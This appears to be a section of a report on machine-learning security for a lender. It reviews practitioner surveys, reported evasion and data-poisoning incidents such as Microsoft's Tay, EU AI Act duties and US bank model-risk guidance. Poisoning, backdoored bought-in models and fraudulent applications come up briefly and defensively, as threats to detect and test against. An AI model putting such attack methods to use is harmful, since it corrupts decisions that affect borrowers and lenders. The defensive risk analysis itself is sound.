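Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a year before their larger survey on access to data and models. They counted how many of seven protective measures each organisation had, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and a procedure for responding to incidents. Organisations had more of these measures if they had already seen an incident, expected to become a target or had used machine learning for longer. Organisation size made no significant difference. A fail-safe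 plan is neither robust optimisation nor a data audit, so these counts don't measure how many firms used either defence.

Respondents who thought poisoning irrelevant to them most often said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data. The 2023 survey suggests that this protects them less than it seems to, since many firms with closed datasets had filled them partly from public sources.

Recent evidence is thin. The industry part of the 2026 study by Kakkad and colleagues had only 12 respondents. Those with a background in cybersecurity were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning had no significant effect. With so few people, one or two different answers could have changed that result. A larger 2026 study of Hugging Face models by Nguyen, Le and Babar is more worrying because it found no sign of provenance checks. No recent survey seems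 to have measured what share of firms use adversarial training or audit their training data.

### Confirmed incidents

In the 2022 survey, 24 of the 139 practitioners (17.3%) had seen somebody get round an AI system at work. When Grosse and colleagues asked what had happened, only five described an attack on machine learning. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks such as criminals using the firm's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave answers too vague to classify.

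Three of the five were evasion attacks. In one, job seekers sent large numbers of applications to learn what worked. In the other two, self-driving vehicles misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

The other two were poisoning. One respondent wrote only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. The other described a partner's employees who labelled training data and, fearing that automation would replace them, stalled or sabotaged the work. This case is most like the lender's, because a partner's staff controlled the labels and had a reason to falsify them. A threat model based only on what an attacker could earn would have missed them, because their motive was not profit.

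Accidents can look like attacks. Another respondent's malware detector got worse after retraining because a badly configured filter had made one family of malware too common in the data. A firm that checked only the detector's performance might have suspected poisoning.

Most publicly documented poisoning cases are old. NIST describes cases involving Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal. According to Kakkad and colleagues, Tay was posting harmful messages within 24 hours of its release. The clearest business cases of evasion are the attempts to fool ID.me's face checks and the altered phishing pages. None of these cases was an attack on a credit model, nor was the alleged fraud at Tricolor.

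Security vendors repeat more dramatic stories on their websites, often without a source. A firm estimating its own risk should leave out any case it can't trace to someone with direct knowledge.

Few attacks on machine learning have been confirmed, which suggests that they have rarely done damage that firms recognised. This also supports the priorities of the security analyst who told Kumar and colleagues that targeted phishing emails and malware were the main threat and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". A lender whose staff share passwords should fix that before it buys adversarial training.

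But attacks may be more common than the few reported cases suggest. When a false application succeeds, the lender eventually records the loss as an ordinary default. Targeted poisoning looks like a model that predicts badly for one small group. A firm that discovers an attack also has commercial reasons not to disclose it.

Two of the survey's 139 respondents (1.4%) reported poisoning. The respondents weren't a random sample, but if they had been, the true share of practitioners who had noticed poisoning could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. If people notice only one attack in five, poisoning would have affected about 7% of respondents. Nobody has measured how many attacks go unnoticed, and the survey didn't collect yearly rates, so the lender can't use it to decide whether the $68,000 review is worthwhile.

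The lender can find better evidence of evasion in its own records. It could pick 300 defaulted loans at random and check the figures on the applications against bank payments. Suppose 12 applications contained false statements that had changed the decision. If the lender has 5,000 defaults a year, it can estimate about 200 successful attacks a year, though the true number is probably between 100 and 350. Multiplying this estimate by the average loss on such a loan gives the current attack losses to use in the cost rule.

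### What the EU AI Act requires

A lender in the European Union will soon also have legal duties under the AI Act, which puts its strictest general requirements on "high-risk" systems. *Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists these systems, including those that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, but excluding those that detect financial fraud. The lender's scoring model is therefore high-risk and a separate fraud filter is not, though the same dishonest applicant may try to fool both. According to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, EU lawmakers listed credit scoring because it affects access to money, housing and electricity and can discriminate between groups. The lender can't avoid the rules by merging the two models, because the European Commission's guidelines treat a whole system as high-risk if one of its functions is, according to the law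 firm William Fry.

These requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, so firms shouldn't count on another delay.

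A private lender's model in use before that date is exempt from the requirements unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The provision doesn't mention retraining. A lender that fits the same kind of model to new loans every quarter could argue that the design stays the same, but that would be harder to argue if the lender also added features or switched from logistic regression to boosted trees.

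Two articles of the Act correspond roughly to the two defences. Article 10 covers data. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers must manage where their data comes from and how they collect, label, clean and update it. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The article doesn't mention deliberate manipulation. An invented borrower is an error, but a lender could carefully remove duplicates and typing mistakes without ever looking for fraud.

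According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and adversarial inputs. This duty would cover a bought-in model with a backdoor or false loan histories from a partner.

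The article also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's weaknesses. It's unclear how this applies to a broker contracted to supply data, who is authorised to send records but not to invent them. The separate wording on data poisoning isn't limited to unauthorised parties, so it is the safer guide for the lender.

Under the EU's amending regulation, a digital product that satisfies the separate EU cybersecurity rules for such products also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements where the two overlap. Compliance with those rules wouldn't necessarily mean the model is accurate and robust enough.

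### Bank supervision and NIST

American bank supervisors have made their general guidance on models less demanding. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on 17 April, replaces guidance from 2011. It covers statistical models and ordinary machine learning, including credit scoring, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

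The agencies advise banks to assess the quality of their data, have independent experts challenge each model, and compare its predictions with what later happened. That comparison should reveal poisoning that makes a model worse for everybody, but it would probably miss a backdoor that nobody has used yet. The sections of their guidance on testing, validation and monitoring don't discuss attackers. The agencies also want banks to understand the data behind models they buy, but acknowledge that vendors may refuse to share it.

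The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models at the same time. The OCC also announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI.

The new guidance leaves out generative AI and agents, so it wouldn't cover a language model that reads payslips. In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for these systems. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* describes a risk assessment based on what a system can do and whether the bank can reverse its actions, rather than on how advanced it is. A simple agent that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners may also ask where a system came from and whether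 the bank relies on an outside supplier. The framework adds no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks and the data-security guidance from CISA and its partners are advisory. The taxonomy gives firms and regulators a common vocabulary and lists possible mitigations for each kind of attack, along with their weaknesses. A lender can use it to check that its threat model hasn't left out a kind of attack, but it isn't a test the lender can pass or fail.

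### No required level of robustness

None of these documents requires a measured level of robustness. Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest by requiring an "appropriate" level, but it sets no number. Developers must declare their system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the article does not require them to do the same for robustness. It also requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually give "appropriate" a more definite meaning.

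A legal minimum for robust accuracy would be hard to write because robust accuracy depends on the attack. A requirement of 50% would mean nothing unless the law also specified the attack. Developers would then train against that attack, which might give little protection against others, so regulators would have to keep changing the test.

If regulators leave the required level of robustness open, two lenders could test identical models against attackers of very different strength and both call the result appropriate. A supervisor could compare the results only if each lender also stated its threat model.

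A lender can set its own standard now. It might require that an attacker who knows the model and can spend $1,000 per application gets no more than 25% of false applications approved, and it could take that limit from its own cost calculation. For poisoning, it might require that no more than 1% of decisions change when it removes any one supplier's records and retrains the model. It should repeat both tests each time it retrains the model.
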